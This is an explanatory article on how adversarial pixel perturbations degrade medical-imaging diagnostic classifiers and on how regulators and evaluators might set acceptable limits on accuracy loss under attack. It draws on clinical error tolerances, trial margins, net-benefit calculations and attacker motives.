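# Adversarial robustness thresholds for diagnostic AI

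## How diagnostic models are attacked and how drift is measured

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. In image classifiers that read mammograms, chest X-rays, retinal photographs or pictures of skin lesions, a change to the pixels too slight for a radiologist to notice can turn a correct result into a wrong one. Researchers measure this weakness by running a model on untouched ("clean") images and then on attacked copies of the same images. The fall in performance, in percentage points, is the model's drift under attack. Engineers also use "drift" for the gradual decline in performance as patients and scanners change over the years, which is a separate problem. A drift limit is the largest fall under attack that a model may show and still count as fit for clinical use.

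Anyone who sets such a limit has to specify which performance measure may fall and under what attack. Both choices greatly change the figure.

### From pixels to a diagnosis

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In an 8-bit greyscale image, each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and software usually divides these by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A neural network multiplies the values by weights set during training, adds up the products, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, and repeats this over many layers. The final output is a score, commonly between 0 and 1, where a higher value means disease is more likely.

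A threshold turns the model's score into a diagnosis. In the software that *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes, a score below the threshold yields "no pathology" and a score at or above it yields "with pathology". Developers choose the threshold, and their choice affects how many cases the model misses and how many false alarms it raises. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease* examines a dangerous change in the retinal vessels of premature infants. At a threshold of 0.5, one network missed 18 of 51 diseased images and raised one false alarm among 47 others. When the threshold was 0.0184, the same network missed only one of the diseased images but raised 25 false alarms.

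Four counts describe the results of a binary diagnostic model: true positives (TP, diseased and flagged), false negatives (FN, diseased and missed), true negatives (TN, healthy and cleared) and false positives (FP, healthy and flagged). The usual performance measures are calculated from these counts.

- Sensitivity = TP / (TP + FN), the share of diseased cases that the model detects.
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP), the share of healthy cases that it clears.
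- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases.

In the retinal example, lowering the threshold raised sensitivity from 64.7% to 98.0% and cut specificity from 97.9% to 46.8%. To evaluate a model independently of any one threshold, developers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold and measure the area under the curve (AUC). An AUC of 1 means that every diseased image scores higher than every healthy one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *MammoDiff*, a mammography study, treats AUC as a summary of how well a model ranks cases. Because AUC depends only on ranking, it can miss some attacks. If an attack lowered every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but sensitivity at the hospital's fixed threshold could fall sharply.

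### How an attack changes the image

In these attacks, the attacker modifies the images given to a trained model already in use, without changing the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies them as evasion attacks.

To find a harmful modification, an attacker can borrow the mathematics of training. During training, a loss function J measures how far the model's output lies from the correct label, and the training software computes how J would respond to a small change in each weight. An attacker who holds the model can compute instead how J would respond to a small change in each pixel. This list of responses is the gradient, ∇J. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack with a single step:

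x' = x + ε · sign(∇J)

Here x is the clean image and x' is the attacked one. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the change. Each pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the effect of such faint changes to their accumulation across many pixels. A simple linear classifier, for example, multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image by a weight, sums the products and converts the sum into a score with the standard logistic function. If every weight has a magnitude of 0.01 and each pixel moves by 2/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the sum falls by 50,176 × 0.01 × 2/255, or about 3.9. That is enough to lower a diseased case's score from 0.88 to 0.13. Random noise of the same strength would typically move the sum by about 0.02, because changes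 in opposite directions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that common ones behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

One step is a crude search, since the gradient changes as soon as the image does. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated form, projected gradient descent or PGD, the standard test:

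xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇J(xₜ)) )

The attacker takes a small step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new image and steps again. If a step moves the image beyond the permitted distance from the original, the projection operator Π brings it back within that distance. Researchers often start the search from several random points within that distance and keep the most damaging result. On two sets of small everyday images, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual examples and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as a sign that gradient-based methods will rarely do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss may exist. The true worst-case drift may therefore be larger than the drift measured with PGD.

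Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the same formula for medical images in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*. They note that changing the loss function extends it from classification to other tasks, such as outlining a tumour.

### The perturbation budget

Evaluators set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attack may make to a scan. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a healthy scan with a diseased one, which would make the test pointless. Evaluators mostly use two norms to measure the size of a change. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm measures the total change across all pixels, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

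An L∞ budget of ε = 2/255 allows an attack to change every pixel at once, each by at most 2 of the 255 steps from black to white, or less than 1% of the range. A pixel with the value 120 may end anywhere from 118 to 122. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains that attack software clips its results to valid values, so a pixel at 254 can rise only to 255.

If all 50,176 pixels of the earlier image change by the full amount allowed, the change has an L2 size of about 1.76 on the 0-to-1 scale. An attacker with an L2 budget of 1.76 could make that change, or could turn three pixels from black to white and leave the rest alone. The L∞ budget rules out the three-pixel change. The difference matters in medicine because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the region that decides the diagnosis often covers only a few pixels.

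A drift figure reported at ε = 2/255 also needs to state the pixel scale, because the size of the perturbation depends on it. In an 8-bit image, 2/255 is two grey levels if pixels run from 0 to 1, but only one if they run from −1 to 1, as they do in many pipelines. In a 12-bit X-ray, with 4,096 levels, 2/255 of the range is about 32 levels.

### What the attacker knows and wants

The budget is one part of a threat model, which is the set of stated assumptions about the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

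The main distinction in attacker knowledge is between white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient ∇J directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit images and see the outputs. Such an attacker can still attempt a transfer attack by building a substitute model and altering images to fool it. These images often fool the target model too. NIST describes a range of gray-box attacks in between, such as those where the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. It considers black-box attacks the most practical and white-box attacks a way to test the worst case. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box tests, reasoning that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but that the reverse does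 not hold.

The attacker's goal affects the measurement just as much. Some attackers want any error, while others want a particular one. The malware writer whom Carlini and colleagues describe, for example, needs a malicious program to pass as harmless and has no use for the opposite mistake. In diagnosis, an attacker can hide disease, which lowers sensitivity, or invent it, which lowers specificity.

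### One attack, several drifts

In this invented example, a hospital tests a model on 1,000 images, 100 of which show disease, and the attack mostly hides disease.

| | Flagged as disease | Cleared as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 diseased, clean images | 90 | 10 |
| 100 diseased, attacked images | 80 | 20 |
| 900 healthy, clean images | 90 | 810 |
| 900 healthy, attacked images | 99 | 801 |

Assume also that no case which was wrong before the attack becomes right after it. The following figures all describe this one attack.

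| Measure | Clean | Attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90.0% | 80.0% | falls 10.0 points |
| Specificity | 90.0% | 89.0% | falls 1.0 point |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 88.1% | falls 1.9 points |
| Flip rate, all correct cases | – | 19 of 900 | 2.1% |
| Flip rate, detected disease only | – | 10 of 90 | 11.1% |

The same result could truthfully be reported by a vendor as a drift of under two points and by a critic as the attack making the model miss a tenth of the patients with disease. The flip rate is the share of correctly classified cases that the attack turns into errors. Its denominator differs from those of the other measures, so it cannot replace them. It can also be much larger than the fall in accuracy, because a transfer attack sometimes corrects a misclassified case by accident, and these corrections offset some of the new errors when accuracy is calculated.

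Accuracy also depends on the share of cases in the test set that have disease. If that share is p, accuracy falls by p times the fall in sensitivity plus (1 − p) times the fall in specificity. With half the images diseased, the attack above would lower accuracy by 5.5 points. In a screening population where 1 person in 200 has the disease, it would lower accuracy by about 1.05 points, and the ten-point loss of sensitivity would account for only 0.05 of that. Cuocolo (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, recommends that radiologists read sensitivity, specificity, AUC and accuracy together with measures calculated for the prevalence in the target population. Results from an attacked test set need the same care as those from a clean one.

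Drift can also be measured as the change in a model's score, which a count of right and wrong answers does not capture. An attack may lower a diseased case's score from 0.95 to 0.55 without changing the diagnosis at a threshold of 0.5, while a drop from 0.51 to 0.49 in another case counts as a flip. The size of the change matters when clinicians see the score or use it to decide which scan to read first, but hardly matters if the model outputs only "disease" or "no disease". Average score change has the advantage of not depending on the threshold, but for that reason it does not show how many patients were missed.

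### Attack success rate

Research papers on attacks tend to report none of these. They report an attack success rate, which they define in different ways. Carlini and colleagues observe that many papers, but not all, require the model to have classified the original image correctly, which makes the rate a flip rate.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (April 2026), Curl, Ampomah and colleagues examined how informative attack success rate alone is about medical imaging models. They tested four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on four image collections, covering tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They ran seven attack methods at five L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, for a total of 3,500 configurations including all pairings of attacked and substitute models. For each configuration, they recorded the success rate, the L2 size of the change, and two standard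 measures of similarity between the attacked and original images, SSIM and PSNR.

The success rate barely correlated with the other measures, at −0.11 with SSIM, −0.04 with PSNR and 0.03 with L2 size. It also changed little with the budget. As ε grew sixteenfold, black-box success against the convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%, and white-box success against the transformers stayed between 99.5% and 100%. Curl and colleagues conclude that success rate alone does not adequately indicate robustness and that evaluators should report it alongside image quality and the size of the change.

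The conclusion is sound, but the flat curves probably have a different explanation from the one offered, which is that attack success is largely unrelated to the size of the change. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, with no further training on medical images, so they very likely misclassified a great many scans before any attack. Curl and colleagues also count every image that is misclassified after the attack, even if it was misclassified before, so these existing errors would count toward the success rate at every budget. Carlini and colleagues list a success rate that fails to rise with the budget among the signs of a faulty evaluation. A rate of 76% still has room to rise, unlike one near 100%. The attacks did have some effect, since white-box success against the convolutional networks was 93% to 94%, well above the black-box figure. The low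 correlations add little independent support, because PSNR and L2 size ranked the configurations in exactly opposite order and both largely track the budget.

Counted this way, the attack in the invented hospital test would have a success rate of 11.9%, of which 10 points are the model's ordinary errors. Readers could not see this unless the clean error rate were reported too.

### The question of a limit

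Views differ on how many points a diagnostic model may lose under attack before it is unfit for clinical use, and on which measure, budget and attacker should define that limit. One view bases the limit on the errors that medicine already tolerates, such as the loss of performance deemed acceptable in a clinical study comparing a new test with an old one. Another bases it on who could realistically alter the images, how they would do it, and how badly a wrong result would hurt the patient. Advocates of proof argue that only a mathematical bound covering every change within the budget should count, because results against known attacks guarantee nothing about the next attack. On the fourth view, the limit should apply to the whole clinical system of software, safeguards and clinicians, because a model's error harms a patient only if the rest of the system fails to catch it.

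## The view that clinical error tolerances should set the limit

On this view, an attack makes a model a somewhat less accurate diagnostic test, and medicine already has ways of judging less accurate tests. A patient whose cancer goes undetected loses the same chance of early treatment whether the lesion was faint or someone had altered the image. If a regulator would license a system that detects 85% of cases, it seems to have no ground for refusing one that detects 92% on clean images and 86% under attack. A stricter rule for attacks would leave patients with the first system, even though the second detects more cases in both conditions.

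An expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, proposed a similar approach for slow drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the group's consensus. The group wants thresholds fixed in advance and tied to clinical concern, from an early warning to critical failure. It suggests measuring drift in several ways, including the fall in AUC and the number of patients whose care would change. It gives no general figures, arguing that these depend on the clinical setting. Extending the scheme to attacks also requires assuming that attack errors affect the same sort of patients as ordinary errors.

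Clinical error tolerances take two forms. A floor is an absolute level, such as 85% sensitivity, below which a test is unacceptable. A permitted loss is relative to a comparator, such as five points below the current test. Only a permitted loss has the same form as a drift limit. Converting a floor into a drift limit requires subtracting it from the model's clean performance, so the limit varies by model.

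### Floors for autonomous eye screening

The clearest minimum accuracy standards for diagnostic AI come from diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, the first system in any field of medicine it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and compared the system's answers with a specialist centre's grading of more detailed images. The system reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, exceeding the stated goals of 85% and 82.5%.

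Taken at face value, the 85% goal would let IDx-DR lose 2.2 points of sensitivity under attack. The trial's statistical test was more lenient, requiring only that the researchers rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, each at a one-sided error rate of 2.5%. The researchers used the higher figures as the assumed performance when calculating how many people to enrol. By a simple binomial calculation, detecting 161 of the 198 diseased participants would have been enough to rule out 75%. The system detected 173, so it could have missed twelve more people, a loss of six points, and still met the sensitivity requirement.

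Abràmoff and colleagues accepted a fall of about that size in their worst-case analysis. Forty participants lacked a complete reference grading. When the researchers assumed that the system was wrong about all of them, sensitivity was 80.7%, and they noted that the trial would still have succeeded.

Little has been published about where these figures came from. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, and the trial report both say that they reflect expected enrolment and regulatory requirements. That explanation concerns sample size more than how many people would lose their sight at a given level. The FDA did not make the figures a general rule. Its requirements for later devices of this type call for sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals but set no minimum.

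In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of AEYE-DS, a later system for the same task, with different goals of 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. Many of them work for the system's maker. In the first trial, sensitivity was 93.0% (95% confidence interval 83.3% to 97.2%), and the interval was entirely above the goal. In the two trials with a handheld camera, the estimates were similar, but the intervals extended below the goal, to 79% and 80%. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues also fault earlier systems for falling below a "meaningful threshold of 90%", which is eight points above the sensitivity goal in their own trials.

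One disease in one country therefore has sensitivity floors of 75%, 82%, 85% and 90%. A model with 93% sensitivity on clean images could lose up to 18, 11, 8 or 3 percentage points under attack, depending on which floor an evaluator adopted.

Supporters of the view can still cite this history. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, ten percentage points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to a stricter reference standard and partly to photographs taken by newly trained staff. The FDA authorised the system at the lower figure, so it evidently cared more about the level reached in practice than about the size of the drop. Ophthalmologists had done worse than the system in earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, with average sensitivities of 33%, 34% or 73% against the same grading scale.

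### Benchmarks for radiologists

Carney, Sickles and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying Minimally Acceptable Interpretive Performance Criteria for Screening Mammography*, asked ten expert radiologists to imagine 100 other radiologists and judge what level of performance was minimally acceptable. After seeing real performance data and revising their answers, the experts settled on a sensitivity of at least 75%, a specificity between 88% and 95%, a recall rate (the share of women called back for more tests) between 5% and 12%, and at least 2.5 cancers detected per 1,000 mammograms.

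These floors were demanding when the panel set them. According to HealthDay, 18% to 28% of US readers would have fallen short on sensitivity or cancer detection, and 34% to 49% on the other measures. The penalty, however, was only a recommendation to consider further training. A drift limit based on such a floor could similarly call for investigation and repair before withdrawal. But a model below the floor affects every hospital that runs it, not just the one caseload a radiologist affects while she retrains.

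Other benchmarks are based on the distribution of performance among practising radiologists. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* sets its floor for cancer detection at the 10th percentile of US readers, 2.4 per 1,000. A reader counts as adequate only if their whole confidence interval lies above that floor. A floor set at the 10th percentile changes as the profession's performance changes, and it always leaves about a tenth of the reference group below it, even if all of them are good.

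Many clinical error tolerances are based on expert opinion. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening*, a systematic review, found 20 quality measures for breast screening in eleven guidelines. Only five of these measures had evidence beyond expert opinion cited in any guideline. The target for recall rates is among the better supported, because observational studies have identified levels above which further positive results do more harm than good.

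These floors also become outdated and don't transfer well to other settings. Health Imaging reports that average US sensitivity rose from 78.7% in data from 1996 to 2008 to 86.9% in a later study. In the later study, 97.1% of radiologists met the recommended range for sensitivity, but only 63% met the range for specificity. A drift limit based on the 75% floor would now let a model that matches average human sensitivity lose almost 12 percentage points.

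Recall rates show the problem of distance. The later US study found that radiologists called 11.6% of mammograms abnormal and detected 5.1 cancers per 1,000. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a programme with two readers per mammogram that recalled 2.33% of women and detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000. These figures can't safely be compared directly, because the women screened and the interval between screenings differed. Even so, Carney's panel would have flagged a recall rate that low as a sign of poor reading, although the programme found more cancers per woman screened than the US average.

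### Disagreement between readers

Supporters of the view can also treat variation among radiologists as a tolerance that medicine accepts without stating it. The US Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams* gives a sensitivity of 80.7% for the reader at the 10th percentile and 93.8% for the reader at the 90th. A woman's chance of having her cancer detected thus seems to vary by 13 points depending on which radiologist reads her mammogram, which makes a drift of five points look modest.

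Much of the 13-point spread is probably due to chance. Each of the 104 readers' figures was based on at least 30 cancers, and on average no more than about 70. Even if every reader had the same true sensitivity of 86.9%, with 70 cancers per reader, the measured figures would span about ten points between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Real differences in skill must therefore be smaller than the published range, and a drift limit should not include the statistical noise.

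In the diagnostic programme that *Beyond mammography screening* describes, a second radiologist independently read 100,358 mammograms between 2001 and 2005. The second reader classified as abnormal 3,205 mammograms (3.2%) that the first had not. In another 16.4%, one reader saw a probably benign finding and the other a normal or clearly benign breast. Without a final diagnosis, nobody can tell which of these disagreements were errors, so they compare better with the share of a model's answers that change under attack than with its loss of sensitivity. The programme also paid for a second reading and a reference centre to deal with disagreement, so these rates are weak evidence of what it was willing to accept.

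Diagnostic software's answers also vary in ordinary use, without any attack. When Dvey-Aharon and colleagues had different novice operators photograph the same people with the handheld camera, AEYE-DS gave the same answer 95.1% of the time. The test covered only 21 participants, but a manufacturer could repeat it cheaply and report the result beside the flip rate under attack.

The spread between readers and the disagreement within a pair describe current practice, not a minimum standard or a permitted loss. Using either as a limit requires the further judgement that current variation is acceptable, and the existence of training thresholds and second readers suggests that many clinicians think it is not.

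### Permitted losses in comparative trials

A trial cannot prove that two tests are exactly equal, so researchers who want to show that a new test is good enough set a non-inferiority margin, δ, before the trial begins. The new test passes if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a loss greater than δ. For sensitivity, this means the lower end of the interval for (new − old) must lie above −δ.

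The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomised more than 100,000 women to AI-supported mammography reading or to standard reading by two radiologists, used both forms of tolerance. For an early safety analysis in 2023, Lång and colleagues set a floor of 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women. The AI group had 6.1 and the standard group 5.1, so detection could have fallen two-fifths below the standard rate and still met the floor. For the main result, in 2026, the researchers used a permitted loss, allowing interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, to be up to 20% more frequent with AI. They were slightly less frequent with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76 with standard reading.

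A 20% margin on interval cancers can be converted roughly into points of sensitivity. Standard reading in MASAI had a sensitivity of 73.8%, so it missed 26.2% of cancers. A fifth more misses would bring that to 31.4% and sensitivity to 68.6%, a permitted loss of about five points. But AI-supported reading started from 80.5%. It could therefore have lost almost twelve points before reaching 68.6%, leaving sampling error aside. In general:

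drift limit = (clean sensitivity of the AI − sensitivity of the comparator) + δ

An evaluator who uses a published margin of five points as the drift limit ignores the difference between the model's initial performance and that of current care. By the logic of the trial, this limit is too strict for a model that outperforms current care. It is too lenient for a model that falls three points short, because only two of the five points remain. The MASAI figures also describe radiologists working with software, so they don't measure how much performance the software alone could lose.

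Comparison is also built into US device regulation. *A Regulatory Science Perspective on Performance Assessment of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Chen, Krainak and colleagues, 2023) explains that a manufacturer of a moderate-risk device must usually show that it is substantially equivalent, including in performance, to one already on the market. IDx-DR had no such predecessor, so it took a separate route for new types of device. A known danger of repeated comparison is that small losses add up. If each new device may be two points worse than the last, five generations can lose ten points without any of them breaking the rule. The same could happen to performance under attack if each model were always compared with the previous model under attack.

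### What error people accept from software

The tolerances above come from human readers or from trials of particular products. In 2023, Lenskjold and colleagues asked staff in a Copenhagen radiology department what error rate they would accept, and the answers averaged 11.3% for humans and 6.8% for AI. The question arose after an algorithm for knee arthritis, a low-risk use, misclassified a patient. The answers amount to absolute minimum accuracies of 88.7% for humans and 93.2% for AI. The survey covered only one department, and a single error rate does not separate missed disease from false alarms. Still, the answers are evidence against simply applying radiologists' benchmarks to software. If a model makes errors in 5% of clean cases, its error rate could rise by 6.3 percentage points before reaching the limit for humans, but by only 1.8 before reaching the limit for AI.

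Besides distrust, scale is a reason for the double standard. Abràmoff, Cunningham and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Utilizing Ophthalmic Images*, point out that a clinician sees perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 different patients in a career, while one algorithm can serve hundreds of millions. Abràmoff has a financial interest in the company behind IDx-DR, which if anything makes the warning more credible. Radiologists' errors are also partly independent, so a second reader catches some of them, but when two hospitals run the same model, an altered image that causes an error in one copy will cause it in the other.

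### When a floor and a permitted loss disagree

Consider two invented models, a floor of 85% sensitivity and a permitted loss of five points from clean performance.

| | Clean sensitivity | Attacked sensitivity | Fall | Floor of 85% | Permitted loss of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 88% | 9 points | passes | fails |
| Model B | 87% | 83% | 4 points | fails | passes |

Under attack, model A detects five more of every 100 diseased patients than model B does. A rule based on permitted loss still rejects A and admits B, because B was not very good to begin with and so loses less. The floor is more sensible for the patient being tested, who doesn't benefit from B's smaller loss.

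A drift limit on its own also rewards the wrong designs. A program that labels every image "disease" has 100% sensitivity, zero specificity and no drift, because no attack can change its answer. More realistically, a developer could meet the limit by accepting lower clean accuracy in exchange for a smaller fall under attack, and the lower accuracy would affect nearly all patients on nearly all days.

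Floors have the opposite weakness, because they ignore how far a model's performance has fallen. A model whose sensitivity drops from 97% to 86% under attack passes, although its clinicians are used to it missing 3 diseased patients in 100 and it now misses 14. The fall is also a sign that the model depends on image features that an attacker can manipulate, and a slightly larger attack budget might take it well below the floor. An evaluator can reasonably set both a floor for sensitivity and specificity under attack and a permitted loss, and investigate any model that stays above the floor but exceeds the permitted loss.

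### Triage, screening and autonomous diagnosis

The harm from a given fall in sensitivity depends on how the software is used. Triage software moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's queue. The US rule *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (Federal Register, 2020) describes such a device as working in parallel with the standard of care, "which remains the default option for all cases". If an attack hides a brain haemorrhage from the software, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later. The relevant harm is this delay, and the regulation *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software* (FindLaw) accordingly lists improved time to review among the results to test, alongside diagnostic accuracy. A limit in percentage points of sensitivity does not measure how long the missed patients wait.

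Rotalinti and colleagues group triage with diagnosis as a use in which even a small rise in missed cases can endanger patients, and contrast both with screening systems that can tolerate more false positives. The tolerance depends on the disease as well as the type of software, because an hour's delay may be as harmful as a missed case for a haemorrhage but harmless for a slow-growing nodule.

In screening, most people are healthy, so a small fall in specificity produces many false alarms. Acceptable error rates also depend on the purpose of the examination. For screening mammograms, Carney's panel set minimums of 75% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity. Experts who used the same method for mammograms that follow up an abnormal screening result set both minimums at 80%. These women are more likely to have cancer, so the experts demanded fewer misses and accepted more false alarms.

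No clinician checks an autonomous system's reading of an image. Abramoff and colleagues distinguish autonomous AI, for which the manufacturer is liable, from assistive software, for which the clinician makes the final decision and is liable. A patient wrongly cleared by IDx-DR goes home until the next examination. The number of people affected by a loss of sensitivity also depends on how common the disease is. In the first AEYE-DS trial, 12.3% of participants had retinopathy that called for referral, so a five-point fall in sensitivity would mean about 60 more missed cases in every 10,000 people tested. In a breast screening population where 1 woman in 200 has cancer, the same fall would mean two or three more.

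### Deriving a limit from net benefit

Net benefit, a measure that Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, combines misses and false alarms in one number and lets an evaluator calculate a separate limit for each use:

NB = TP/N − (FP/N) · p/(1−p)

N is the number of people tested, and p is the risk of disease at which one would act, for instance by recalling a woman for further tests. Someone who would recall at a risk of 2% accepts 49 needless recalls for each cancer found, so each false positive counts as 1/49 of a true positive (0.02/0.98).

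Let π be the share of people tested who have the disease. If an attack lowers sensitivity by ΔSe and specificity by ΔSp, net benefit falls by

π · ΔSe + (1 − π) · ΔSp · p/(1−p)

The attacked model is worth using as long as this loss is smaller than the net benefit the clean model adds over the alternative. Suppose the clean model adds a net benefit of 0.0005, which equals finding five more cases per 10,000 people with no extra false alarms. At a disease prevalence of 1%, 100 of those people have the disease. If sensitivity falls by five percentage points and specificity stays the same, the model misses five more of them and the gain is lost, so the drift limit is five points.

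A fall in specificity can use up the same allowance. With p at 2%, a fall of 2.5 points produces nearly 250 more false alarms per 10,000 people, which count as much as five missed cases. If sensitivity has already fallen by two points, specificity can fall by only 1.5 points.

The five-point result adds little information. When specificity does not change, prevalence cancels out, so a gain of 0.0005 at 1% prevalence just restates a five-point advantage in sensitivity. The formula becomes informative when sensitivity and specificity both change, or when the AI's advantage is fewer false alarms.

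How much sensitivity a diagnostic system can acceptably lose depends on what patients would have without it. Fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, so for many of them the alternative to IDx-DR is no examination. With the system's specificity of 90.7%, a prevalence of 24% (about that of the trial) and a willingness to refer at a risk of 10%, its net benefit compared with no examination would stay positive until sensitivity fell to about 3%. Compared with an ophthalmologist who has the same specificity and a sensitivity of 73%, the system could lose only 14 percentage points of sensitivity before its net benefit fell below the ophthalmologist's. The 3% figure is absurd as a safety limit because the formula treats a missed patient as no worse off than an untested one, but someone with a false all-clear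 may ignore blurred vision or skip the next appointment.

These calculations also assume that every image is attacked. If attackers reach one image in 100, the expected loss shrinks a hundredfold. In the example with 1% prevalence, an attack that reduced sensitivity from 90% to zero would then reduce net benefit by 0.00009, less than a fifth of the gain, so the calculation would permit any amount of drift. That result is correct as an average over everyone tested, but the loss would fall entirely on the patients whose images were altered. To choose between the two calculations, an evaluator needs to know how often attackers would act and whom they would target, which can't be learned from clinical error rates.

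## The view that the threat and the possible harm should set the limit

Clinical error rates measure how a test performs when nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker chooses the patient, the image and the direction of the error, and can often try again after a failure. A hospital therefore can't estimate the damage an attack would do from its past error rates. People who treat this as a security problem conclude that the limit must depend on who could alter an image, how easily, and what the wrong diagnosis would do to the patient.

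Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2019, stress that the pixel pattern of an attack has "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, ran a control that supports this. Attacking retinal models with PGD lowered their average AUC from 0.86 to 0.56, while moving the same pixel changes to random positions in the image gave an average of 0.85. A clinic could therefore use such a model on noisy photographs for years without learning how much an attack would reduce its accuracy.

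Averages also understate what an attacker can achieve by picking cases. Suppose a model correctly classifies all 50 borderline moles in a set of 1,000 test images, and an attack flips its answers on those 50 and no others. Accuracy falls by only five percentage points, but a dishonest dermatologist who submits only borderline moles gets the answer he wants every time. An attacker can also try repeatedly. An attack that works on one attempt in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts.

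### Who gains from a wrong diagnosis

*Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) and the *Science* article that followed in 2019 give the fullest early account of why someone might attack medical AI. Both start with American billing. Many US doctors earn a fee for each procedure, insurers try to pay for fewer procedures, and both sides already shape the records that decide a claim. Some doctors "upcode", billing for a more expensive service than the one they performed. The *Science* article calls medical fraud a $250 billion industry.

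Finlayson and colleagues expect attacks on medical images to escalate in stages. An insurer might refuse to pay for removing a mole unless a melanoma model confirms the diagnosis. Fraudsters would first submit photographs of other people's cancers. The insurer could respond by checking that each image belongs to the patient, since retinal photographs, X-rays and pictures of skin are often as distinctive as fingerprints. Fraudsters would then have to alter the patient's own image so slightly that it still passes the check. Borderline moles would suit this best, because experts already disagree about them and a human reviewer could hardly prove that anything was wrong. The 2018 paper cites a Florida dermatologist, sentenced to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, as the kind of person who might do this.

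Their other cases involve different people who want different errors.

| Who attacks | Error they want | What suffers | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist with a fee per procedure | Benign mole read as malignant | Specificity | A patient has needless surgery |
| Insurer | Mild retinopathy read as healthy | Sensitivity | A patient goes without treatment |
| Company testing a cancer drug | Tumour measured as smaller after treatment | Accuracy of the measurement | Later patients receive a drug that works less well than the trial suggested |

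Both sensitivity and specificity need limits, because a limit on sensitivity alone would not catch the dermatologist and a limit on specificity alone would not catch the insurer. Not all the motives are greedy. In one of the 2019 examples, a doctor who is sure that her patient needs an opioid words the record so that the insurer's risk model approves the drug.

These cases were hypothetical. In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet found a cutting-edge attack of this kind in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019), where two of them worked, said that such attacks had yet to have a significant impact in practice. Widespread billing fraud shows that people are willing to cheat, but also that they have easier ways to do it. A doctor who can pick a better-paid code from a list has little reason to construct an adversarial image. The argument from motive is strong only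 where a model's answer decides a payment, an approval or a treatment and nobody looks at the image again.

Finlayson and colleagues did not ask for a strict limit either. They thought holding back every vulnerable algorithm might do more harm than good, because such software could improve care for millions and adequate resistance to attacks was not close. They also warned that early rules could lock regulators into inaccurate threat models. Both points are reasons not to set a single demanding threshold for all devices.

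### What the attacker has to know

To show that the attacks were feasible, Finlayson and colleagues trained three standard-design classifiers, for diabetic retinopathy, collapsed lung and melanoma. On clean images, the models were 91.0%, 94.9% and 87.6% accurate, respectively. A white-box PGD attack with an L∞ budget of 0.02 reduced all three to 0%. When the attacker had to build the altered images on a substitute model, accuracy was 0.01% for retinal images, 15.1% for chest X-rays and 37.9% for skin images.

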